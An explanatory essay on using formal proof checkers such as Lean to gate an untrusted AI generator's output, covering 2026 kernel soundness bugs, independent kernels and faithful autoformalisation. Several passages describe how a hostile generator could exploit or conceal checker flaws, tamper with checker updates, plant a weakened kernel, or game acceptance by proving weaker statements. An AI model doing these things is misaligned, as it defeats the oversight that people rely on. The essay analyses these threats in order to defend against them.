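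Training A to recognise this program doesn't help, because somebody can write another program that consults the new version of A. The problem also arises when A only has to say whether a program stops within a time limit. For any limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program with a short proof that it won't stop within T steps, but A must run for almost T steps before it can safely give that answer. They prove a similar result for systems that give probabilities and only have to be roughly right.

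The result is less damaging to proof-checked AI than it sounds. People trust the checker, and therefore the gate that lets through only checked claims. They don't trust the generator, so the theorem sets no limit on its abilities. The generator may well work out that the program stops, but its argument assumes that the gate never passes a false claim. The checker would need that assumption as an axiom before it could accept the argument, and a new program of the same kind could then be built for the stronger checker. People have no special insight either, because they also reach the answer by assuming that the gate is sound, and their proof fails if it isn't.

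The gate can also decline to answer, which counts as safe by definition. So the theorem only shows that a safe and trusted gate must sometimes decline a problem that people could solve. The problems it constructs involve programs that query the gate about themselves, which a pump rule or a packet filter doesn't do. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, more speculatively, that such self-reference may be plausible once AI systems are general-purpose, since an AI might write a program that calls the same AI. But the generator can often write such a program so that it halts no matter what the AI answers, and then prove that it halts.

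### When the output is itself a neural network

People may also ask the generator to design another AI. If that AI is a neural network, the proof has to be about a neural network, which checking outputs was meant to avoid.

The most direct proof is to run the network on every possible input. If the input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million lists, which a computer can manage. Each number added to the list multiplies the work by 64, so the method soon becomes impractical.

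A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once and usually loses precision. Suppose a network makes two copies of an input between 0 and 1, and later subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0. But if the proof records only that each copy is between 0 and 1, it can show only that the result is between −1 and 1. Treating inputs above and below one half separately narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5, but doubles the number of cases. In a large network, errors like this build up from layer to layer until the proof establishes nothing useful.

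Knowing how the network works can make the proof shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tested this on very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had a single layer and had learned to pick the largest number from a list. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers turn an explanation of how a network works into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy on a given range of inputs. In the 2024 experiments, a better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs, and explanations more faithful to the network gave guarantees closer to its real accuracy.

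The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for every number in the network exactly, and what it leaves out looks like noise. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all these errors push the answer in the wrong direction. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of typical cases. This may be reasonable for a network from ordinary training, but a hostile generator could choose the numbers so that the errors combine to cause harm.

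A guarantee of accuracy on most inputs is also weak against a hostile generator, which could confine the harm to the rest. Safety usually requires a proof that covers every input.

It may be easier to prove something about the system around the network. In the tank example, suppose a simple program switches the pump off whenever the level is below 2, switches it on whenever the level is 7 or above, and lets a neural network decide in between. From a level between 2 and 7, the next level is between 0 and 8 whether the network switches the pump on or off. The earlier invariant therefore still holds, and proving it requires no facts about the network. This works because a simple rule can prevent an overflow. It doesn't help when safety depends on the network's judgement, such as when it has to recognise a pedestrian.

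### Wentworth and Christiano on delegating work

Whether checking is easier than finding also matters to people who want AI systems to do research on AI safety. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano disagree about how well this would work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of their disagreement to a belief he attributes to Christiano, that checking solutions is generally easy. If it were, Wentworth says, delegating this research to AI would make perfect sense.

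Wentworth thinks the claim that checking is generally easier than finding is badly wrong. He says that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought the object because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix them. He expects research by AI systems to have hidden flaws for the same reason.

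A comment under Christiano's post objects that he needs only a weaker claim. Checking can be hard, as long as it takes less work than producing something equally good yourself. Someone who buys a fridge without fully understanding it is still much better off than someone who tries to build one. This argument works for fridges, whose makers aren't trying to harm the buyer, but it is less reassuring when a single hidden flaw could be disastrous and the supplier may have put it there on purpose.

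Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram. Engineers need years to write the code, but anyone can quickly check whether the site works. That check covers only the features a visitor tries out, so it won't reveal security holes.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a mathematical counterexample. Writing a program that stops is trivial, but no general method can decide whether any given program stops. One reply is that people can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for another. But an adversary would look for programs that seem obviously fine and aren't, which is a serious problem for a human reviewer. With formal proofs, this problem arises only if the checker is unsound, because the decision doesn't depend on how a program looks.

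Security flaws can be very hard to find, but once an AI points one out, people can usually confirm it. In the same discussion, a reader objects that confirming flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. A formal proof can rule out every flaw that the specification covers. Necula and Lee's proofs, for example, ruled out all forbidden memory accesses at once.

Formal proof helps much less with Wentworth's main worry, that people don't know what to look for. A commenter on his post imagines an AI that proves mathematically that a certain fridge is best for the buyer's long-term values. A checker could confirm every step, but the proof wouldn't help the buyer tell whether its premises described those values correctly.

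The same comment argues that even for ordinary software, formally stating what you want can take as much work as writing the code. That may be true of a complete description of what a program should do, but a safety specification can be much shorter because it only has to rule out certain harms. The same specification can also be used for many programs. Appel and colleagues' definition of safety was short, but it only had to rule out faults that engineers already knew how to define.

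## Whether the checker can be fooled

A formal proof rules out a fault only if the checker is sound, which is easy to take for granted. In July 2026, an invalid proof written with an AI's help passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker. Two months earlier, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) had described a system that uses AI to prove cryptographic code correct. It stated that Lean's kernel checks every proof, "so AI output cannot compromise soundness".

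### What soundness rests on

A checker gives the right answer only if all of these are right:

- **The logic.** If the axioms and rules contradict each other, even a program that follows them perfectly will accept proofs of false statements.
- **The checker's code.** A programmer may leave out a check or write it wrongly, as with the reversed modus ponens.
- **The compiler and runtime.** The compiler turns the code into machine instructions. The runtime is supporting code that handles such things as memory while the program runs. An error in either can make a correctly written checker give a wrong answer.
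- **The hardware.** A faulty memory chip can turn a rejection into an acceptance.
- **The permitted axioms.** Lean users can add any statement as an axiom, including the one they are supposed to prove. People therefore have to look at which axioms a proof uses.

Running the same checker on another computer would expose a hardware fault, but it would repeat any mistake in the code. A checker that somebody else wrote in a different programming language would probably expose both, and most compiler errors too. It wouldn't help if the logic were contradictory, because both checkers would follow the same rules.

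People can rely on a mathematical argument to trust Lean's logic. Carneiro described a model of it in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so a contradiction in Lean's logic would also mean a contradiction in set theory. The errors people found in 2026 were in code.

No such argument covers everything the checker depends on. A participant in the Lean community's online chat, recorded in the Zulip Chat Archive, points out that even verified tools usually depend on unverified compilers. A proof that the compiler is correct would also need a checker, and that checker would have to be compiled too.

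### Accidents and searches

A flaw in a kernel may do no harm for years, because it usually involves a strange combination of features that no mathematician has a reason to use. In Lean, an honest mistake also has to get past the *elaborator*, the program that turns what the user types into complete formal statements. The elaborator has its own checks, which catch most honest mistakes. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Carneiro describes the kernel as a kind of backup plan in case of bugs in the elaborator, which is much bigger and more likely to have them.

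Lean lets users write programs that build definitions and proofs and pass them straight to the kernel, skipping the elaborator. This technique, called metaprogramming, has many legitimate uses, but an attacker can also use it to give the kernel input that the elaborator would never have produced.

Searching for a proof that passes also makes flaws matter more. Suppose people ask a generator to prove a false statement and let it keep trying until the checker accepts something. The statement has no valid proof, so the search can only succeed by finding a flaw. This can happen even if the generator isn't hostile and doesn't recognize the flaw.

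Suppose that one in a billion faulty proofs triggers a certain flaw in the checker. A mathematician who makes a thousand mistakes in a career has about a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it. A generator that makes ten billion faulty attempts will trigger it about ten times.

Training can make this worse. If developers reward an AI whenever the checker accepts its proof, they also reward it for exploiting flaws in the checker, which makes it more likely to do so again. If a flaw lets the AI prove a contradiction, it can use the same trick for every request, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

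Lean's source code is public, so a hostile AI that is good at finding security holes can read the kernel and look for missing checks.

### The errors found in 2026

In March 2026, Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, to look for flaws in Lean and in Rocq, another proof assistant. De Moura replied that an attacker would have to fool several independent kernels. If a proof exploits a flaw in one kernel, a kernel written by different people will probably reject it.

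On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use the flaw to make the kernel accept any theorem. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted. The flaw did not affect comparator, the tool that the manual recommends for checking untrusted proofs, because comparator exports the proof as plain data and checks it separately.

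Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have tried for nearly a century to settle the conjecture.

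The disproof contained none of the placeholders that Lean users put where a proof is missing. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. But the disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited two unrelated errors, one in each kernel. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of data type. Nanoda checked that part but didn't make a separate check on a name.

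On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported the flaw in Lean's kernel. De Moura's team produced a fix within an hour. Unlike Hulin's flaw, this one could be exploited even when people used comparator, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) states.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the error in nanoda, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models strong enough to find the flaw had simply become available. If the model used Chen's report, publishing a fix can help an attacker against anyone who hasn't installed it.

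De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the disproof needed a different error in each of two programs, but that people must keep both programs up to date. This is right about the disproof, which a current copy of nanoda would have rejected. But one proof can exploit two unrelated errors together, so needing both offers little protection against someone who knows about them.

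Checking with another kernel, Carneiro's lean4lean, would not have helped, because it had the same flaw as the official kernel. Its code for these data types was a port of the official code. Carneiro was trying to prove lean4lean correct, but the proof did not yet cover that code. De Moura says that trying to finish the proof would have exposed the flaw.

The Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, then went looking for more errors. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, which found several other programming mistakes in the official kernel. Nanoda caught all of them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the summer's fixes, and six of them concern errors that could, or possibly could, have made the kernel unsound:

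| What the kernel got wrong | Soundness error? | Affected users of comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| It allowed undefined variables in one kind of definition (Hulin's flaw) | Yes | No |
| It did not check some parts of nested data types (the Collatz flaw) | Yes | Yes |
| It checked too little for undefined variables elsewhere | Possibly | No |
| It mishandled part of the system for combining files | Yes | No |
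| It failed to recognise some ways of writing the type of logical statements | Yes | Yes |
| It accepted names that could clash with its own internal names | Yes | No |

Of these errors, only the Collatz flaw and the one involving the type of logical statements could get a bad proof past comparator.

Some users suggested restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could write such an attack. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. He argues that the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, wherever they come from. A checker that screens an untrusted AI's output needs to do the same.

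De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, about a wider search for soundness bugs in the kernel. In October, he cited both postmortems when he wrote that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including its kernel. The people who used AI to find these flaws reported them, and Lean's developers fixed them, but a hostile generator would have good reason to keep any flaw it found secret.

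### How much an extra checker helps

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose people send a generator 100,000 requests, and half of them have a safe output with a valid proof. The generator finds 90% of these proofs, so the checker accepts 45,000 valid ones. Suppose the generator also has a 1% chance of exploiting a flaw in the checker on each of the other 50,000 requests, which have no valid proof. The checker then accepts about 500 invalid proofs as well. Of the roughly 45,500 outputs that people use, about 1.1% have no valid proof of safety.

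People could add a second checker and use only what both accept. If the second checker also fails 1% of the time, independently of the first, it lets through 5 of the 500 invalid proofs that the first accepted. But the two may share some weaknesses, and if the second fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, it lets through 50.

| Checkers | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Share of accepted outputs without a valid proof |
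|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45,000 | 500 | about 1.1% |
| Two, failing independently | 45,000 | 5 | about 0.01% |
| Two, with a tenth of failures in common | 45,000 | 50 | about 0.11% |

The extra checker reduces the risk of being fooled a hundredfold if the checkers fail independently, but only tenfold if they share a tenth of their failures. Copied code causes shared failures, as it did in lean4lean's port. Two programmers may also misread the same rule or rely on the same faulty library.

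The result also depends on how hard the requests are. If only 1% of the 100,000 requests have a valid proof, the generator finds 900 of those proofs, while the other 99,000 requests yield 990 invalid ones. With one checker, more than half of the accepted outputs have no valid proof. People would probably want a powerful AI most for difficult requests, where an accepted proof is most likely to be invalid.

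Assuming a separate 1% chance for each request is optimistic, because a generator that has found one general flaw in the checker can use it every time. In the original example, the checker would then accept invalid proofs for all 50,000 requests that have no valid proof, and these invalid proofs would outnumber the valid ones.

Multiplying the two failure rates is also misleading when the attacker is deliberate. An attack succeeds if a single proof can fool every checker and the generator can find that proof. Each additional kernel makes this harder, because the same proof must also exploit a flaw in that kernel, but no fixed percentage describes how much harder. In July, two kernels were not enough to protect people who had an old copy of nanoda.

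Extra checkers also help people discover attacks. Disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone, according to a June presentation by Lean (2026). If a proof fools one kernel but not another, people can examine the proof and fix the flaw in the kernel it fooled. A hostile generator therefore risks revealing its attack each time it tries one.

Checking a proof with several kernels works only if people investigate when the kernels disagree. If they let the generator keep trying until all the kernels accept its proof, they are helping it search for a proof that fools every kernel. They could limit the number of attempts, or keep one kernel private and run it only at the end, so that the generator can't use its results to adjust the proof.

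### Kernels with proofs of their own

Lean's developers have encouraged more people to write kernels. The June presentation lists four, including the official C++ kernel and nanobruijn, another Rust kernel. Anyone can submit a kernel to the Lean Kernel Arena, which now also tests whether each one rejects the Collatz exploit. The online version of comparator runs nanoda by default, and the developers track its fixes daily.

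In October, Lean began shipping with four kernels besides the official one: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A single command exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. A stricter setting also runs the other four, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. An ordinary version might instead give a wrong answer without warning.

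Con-leche is the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and comes with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. The proof shows that every *environment* (a collection of definitions and theorems) that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction is false in every model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one.

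The theorem about con-leche covers every possible input, whereas a test such as the Kernel Arena covers only the invalid proofs that somebody has thought of. De Moura says the theorem eliminates programming mistakes in the kernel as a class. Con-leche is also no slower than the official kernel, and it needs 31% fewer instructions to check Mathlib.

The theorem is about con-leche's code, but errors in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the running program behave differently. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Lean's and Rust's compilers are very unlikely to share an error, so running both kernels protects against most compiler errors. It offers much less protection against a mistake in the consistency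 proof, because con-ron relies on the same proof.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks. On the first day, the official kernel and lean4lean each accepted all 175,187 files one by one. Nanoda and con-leche accepted the full exported proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files were identical to the official copies, so nobody had tampered with the definitions the proof relied on.

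The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported full confidence in the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled it on their own machines and obtained the same exported file, so a hardware fault is a very unlikely explanation. Con-ron and several checkers by outside programmers had also accepted the proof. These checkers all worked on exported data, so they could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

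This is about as thorough as checking currently gets, but it took a community effort for one famous theorem. A gate that handles thousands of outputs a day would have to automate most of it.

### Claude's proof about Claude's checker

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that having one computer check another's work sounds "worryingly circular", but responds that Lean's kernel exists in several programming languages and works quite differently from an AI model. The circularity is greater with Con-leche, one of the kernels that accepted the Riemann proof. Claude helped to find that proof, and also wrote both Con-leche and the proof that Con-leche is consistent.

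People don't have to take Claude's word for the proof about con-leche, because the official kernel checked it, and Claude did not write that kernel. But the official kernel had several soundness errors in the summer. If another one remains, the kernel could have accepted an invalid proof.

Even so, the proof that con-leche is consistent greatly reduces what people have to trust. They need the official kernel to have been right about that one proof, rather than about every proof that any generator ever sends. The kernel may have many flaws, but the theorem holds as long as its proof doesn't exploit any of them.

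An honest mistake by Claude would be unlikely to coincide with a flaw in the kernel. Deliberate deception would be more serious, because an AI that knew of a secret flaw in the kernel could write another kernel with a hidden weakness and use the flaw to "prove" that kernel consistent. Nothing in de Moura's account suggests that Claude did this, but the scheme is meant to work without people having to rely on an AI's good intentions.

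People can make such a deception much harder by checking the consistency proof with other kernels, such as nanoda. They can also recheck it whenever somebody repairs a flaw in a kernel, since the repaired kernel would reject a proof that depended on that flaw. They still have to read the theorem themselves to make sure it describes the property they care about.

Using a kernel to check a proof of its own soundness is no use, because a kernel that accepts proofs of everything would accept that proof too. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a related result about logic. It shows that a formal system that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a program can check, can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case it can prove anything.

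Con-leche's proof gets around this by assuming that the set theory used in the model is consistent. The theorem is that if this set theory is consistent, con-leche never accepts a proof of a contradiction. People could prove the assumption in a stronger system, but then they would have to assume that the stronger system is consistent. Building more kernels doesn't remove the need to take some logical assumption on trust.

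A contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory is less of a concern in practice than errors in the checker's code. Mathematicians have worked with set theory for over a century, and a contradiction in those axioms would undermine much of mathematics, not only proof-checked AI. A hostile AI would probably find it easier to look for a missing check in the code.

### Errors outside the kernel

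AI agents also found errors that a perfect kernel would not have prevented. Ten agents had built lean-zip, a program that compresses files, and proved in Lean that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes how the blogger asked a Claude agent to attack lean-zip. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up if it learned that the code was verified.

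The agent used *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of unusual or damaged inputs to see whether it fails. After more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two problems elsewhere.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which no theorem covered. This part accepted the size recorded in a file without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program compares the recorded size with the real size first.

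The other problem was in Lean's runtime and affected every version up to that time. When a program tried to reserve an enormous amount of memory, the calculated size could wrap around to a small number, like a car's mileage counter going past its last digit. The runtime then reserved far too little space, and the program wrote data past the end of it. Attackers often use errors of this kind to take control of programs.

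The verified code did very well in this test. The blogger compares the result with an earlier fuzzing study that found bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, a verified compiler, but none in its verified optimisation passes. When the generator is untrusted, though, the runtime error is more worrying than the crash, because checkers depend on the runtime too. Con-leche is written in Lean and has to read large files that a hostile generator may have designed, and a memory error could let such a file interfere with the program checking it. The sandbox and the kernel that stops when its memory is corrupted are sensible precautions against this.

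Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the security company's staff found a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code in September, while using GPT-5.6 to review code. For certain extreme inputs to a Lean function that extracts part of a piece of text, the function's logical definition and its compiled version gave different answers. A proof that used both answers reached a contradiction, which was then used to produce a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

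The proof used an option that lets Lean run compiled code and adopt the result as an axiom, so using the option means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. The kernel was not at fault. The extra axiom appeared next to the three standard ones in the list that Lean prints for the theorem, so anyone who looked at the list would have known that the proof relied on something more. Lean's developers fixed the memory problem within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

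A gate can block this trick automatically by rejecting any proof that uses an axiom outside a short approved list. Sutherland ran the same check on the Riemann proof. He compiled it with a version of Lean that still had the mismatch, but the proof's main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, so it can't have used this trick.

An attacker may also replace the checker instead of exploiting a flaw in it. A commenter on Hacker News, an online forum, worries that some AI will see hacking the distribution of proof checkers as the obvious way to get its proof accepted, and expects such attempts to be much more common than soundness bugs. Daily updates protect against known flaws, but they also give an attacker a new chance each day to slip in a corrupted copy. People who run a gate should verify where each update came from and deny the generator access to the machine that installs it.

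### Smaller kernels

Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants for decades, discusses the Collatz case in the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* He writes that he isn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and another could turn up tomorrow. He asks why Lean's kernel has to do so much.

The Collatz flaw was in the code for *inductive types*, which are data types defined by listing the ways to build their members. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. The definition of a *nested* inductive type uses another inductive type, as with a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for these types, and several of the summer's other repairs were to the same part of the code.

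In Milner's design for Edinburgh LCF, only the kernel's rules can create theorems. This allows a program outside the kernel to build a complicated data type out of simpler ones and prove that it has the right properties. If that program contains a mistake, the kernel rejects a step and the user doesn't get the data type. With Lean's design, a mistake in the corresponding code can produce a false theorem.

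HOL Light builds its data types this way, which helps explain why its kernel has fewer than 500 lines. The drawback is longer proofs, because they have to include steps the kernel would otherwise perform. The largest Lean projects already strain the computers that check them. Moving inductive types out of Lean's kernel would also change the logic that millions of lines of existing proofs depend on.

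Lean's developers are trying to simplify the kernel without going that far. Arthur Adjedj is renovating the official kernel, while Breitner makes the same changes in con-leche and repairs its consistency proof, so that the renovation doesn't introduce new holes. Adjedj is also working on even simpler kernels, partly so that it's easier to confirm their specification is right.

A very simple Lean kernel would be especially useful for checking the proof about con-leche. It could be slow, because it would check that proof only once for each new version. If people could read and understand all of its code, they would no longer need to rely on the official kernel for the one proof that con-leche's soundness depends on.

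## Whether the theorem proved is the one that was meant

Even a perfect kernel accepts valid proofs of the wrong statement, because it checks a proof only against the formal statement, not against the English sentence that statement is supposed to express. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, gives the example of someone who wants to formalise the fact that every prime number above 2 is odd, but writes "if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd". Lean accepts a very short proof, because 4 is not prime and so no number meets both conditions. The theorem is true, but it doesn't show that any prime is odd.

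If a person writes the statement, the AI has to prove it or fail, but an AI that also writes the statement can succeed by choosing one that is easier to prove. As with flaws in the kernel, this can happen even if the AI isn't hostile, because an AI that keeps trying until Lean accepts something will tend to end up with whatever is easiest to get accepted. A weak statement is usually much easier to find than a kernel bug.

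In *autoformalisation*, an AI translates ordinary language into a formal language. According to the same lecture, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof translated around a million competition problems for its own training. The best evidence on how such translations go wrong comes from mathematics, where experts can compare the formal statement with a published one.

### Buzzard's questions

In his November post on Xena, Buzzard lists questions to ask before believing that an AI-written proof is right because Lean checked it. He first asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, and then whether the code compiles.

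He gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They define the statement that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still compiles the definition.

Forgetting to exclude 0 is fairly harmless, because it makes the statement false and nobody can prove a false statement. Making a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone remembers to exclude 0 but writes "n = 3" instead of "n at least 3". The checker would accept a proof of this statement, which is true but covers only a case that mathematicians knew in the eighteenth century.

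A Lean expert can spot the error in two lines. But many modern theorems rely on concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet define, so the definitions have to come with the statement. Buzzard mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, whose statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code that aren't in Mathlib.

Another of his examples is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced a Lean proof that the list is complete. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that fix what the theorem means. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the general families. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked those definitions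 carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it.

That is good evidence against some mistakes. If a wrong definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and have no proof. But if a wrong definition let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would still be true and might be easier to prove. In the extreme case, a definition that covered every group would make the theorem trivial.

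In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard finds that in around 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself.

OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were finished. He has no reason to think the other papers would fail his tests, which no one has run yet. But someone who hears that a paper comes with compiling Lean code could easily conclude that Lean has confirmed the main result.

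### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time, and published both a written proof and a Lean version. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Willison, its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalise and verify it in Lean. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

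The theorem is more specific than the headlines. According to the description of OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the collection of Lean files, the equations break down for a suitable starting motion and a suitable outside force on the fluid. The prize problem explicitly allows an outside force, so including one isn't a mistranslation. But someone who had read only that "the equations break down" might imagine a fluid with no outside force on it.

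*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean check gives no assurance that the written proof is right. It distinguishes two tasks that people call autoformalisation. In one, the theorem already has a correct Lean statement, and the AI succeeds if it turns the written proof into any Lean proof of that statement. In the other, the AI has to preserve the meaning of a whole text, including its definitions, intermediate results and arguments.

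To show the difference, they gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked for the same argument in Lean. The AI returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation, so Lean's acceptance of it was not evidence about whether the argument they had submitted was valid.

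They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes files. One step in the paper bounds the size of the solution of an auxiliary equation and its derivatives. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the function on the other side of the equation, whereas the Lean code uses m + 5. The paper's claim is therefore stronger than the one Lean checked. In another step, about pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

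Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen also thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. So the two sides mainly differ over how much the Lean code supports the paper. Checking the paper directly is slow. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the proof is technically correct but find its 166 pages very hard to learn from.

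This kind of mismatch is less serious for proof-checked AI than for mathematicians. Someone who installs the pump rule from the tank example needs the theorem that the tank never overflows, and can ignore the generator's explanation of why. The explanation would matter if people relied on it for something the theorem doesn't cover, such as adapting the rule to a larger tank.

### The theorem on translation

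Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can always translate mathematics faithfully. Their argument starts with a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is simple algebra, provided n exists.

Suppose the equation is x + y = n. It has a solution for every n (x = n, y = 0), so there is no smallest n without one, and r is undefined. Yet Bastounis and colleagues give a Lean translation that compiles. The translation uses a standard function for the smallest number in a set, which returns 0 if the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and accepts the algebra.

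A faithful translator would have to notice that n doesn't exist. For equations with at least nine unknowns besides n, Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this in every case, not even one that could somehow find out whether any other program stops. With more complicated definitions, they can make the task harder than any given level of a standard ranking of unsolvable problems. They sum this up by calling faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem".

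This applies to a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists. It doesn't rule out one that sometimes gives up, and Bastounis and colleagues themselves say that a translator must admit there are cases it can't resolve. A cautious translator could refuse to use n until somebody has proved that n exists. This would lose some good translations, just as a sound checker has to reject some safe programs. The theorem also doesn't show how often such definitions come up, and people who write safety specifications can usually avoid them.

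The default value is a more practical worry. Lean also defines any number divided by zero as 0. Suppose a specification requires a device's failure rate to be below 1%, and defines that rate as failures divided by tests. An untested device has a failure rate of 0/0, which is 0 in Lean, so it meets the specification. The specification should also have required a minimum number of tests.

### A dispute over the word "existence"

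A Lean theorem can also match its accompanying paper and still fall short of what people expected. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. The company described this as part of another Millennium Prize problem. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the mathematician Peter Woit complained that the announcement didn't explain what "existence" meant.

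After a committee of physicists released the Lean code, Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI had proved only a weak form of existence. Mathematicians can sometimes show that a series of approximations has at least one limit without learning much about that limit. Under the official description of the prize problem, such a result counts only with a proof that the limit has certain properties, and Woit says OpenAI has not supplied one.

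The committee also published assessments of the material. Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that those on Yang–Mills mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the claims in ordinary language. This check is useful, and Buzzard asks for it first, but it doesn't establish whether those claims amount to the announced result. Woit is a harsh critic of the whole project, but readers can check this objection by comparing the theorem with the prize description.

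### How often AI translations fail

In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. In its paper, Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked at that book and couldn't find a single statement without a fatal error. He put the true figure at 0%. Another reader, Brian Nugent, found that the project had proved about 60% of the results in an algebraic geometry book, but that these seemed to be exactly the ones already in Mathlib.

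These findings come from individual critics in an online discussion and concern two of the 26 books. The case is worrying because Meta had tried to check whether the translations were faithful, mainly by using other AIs, and those checks failed badly for at least McCarthy's book.

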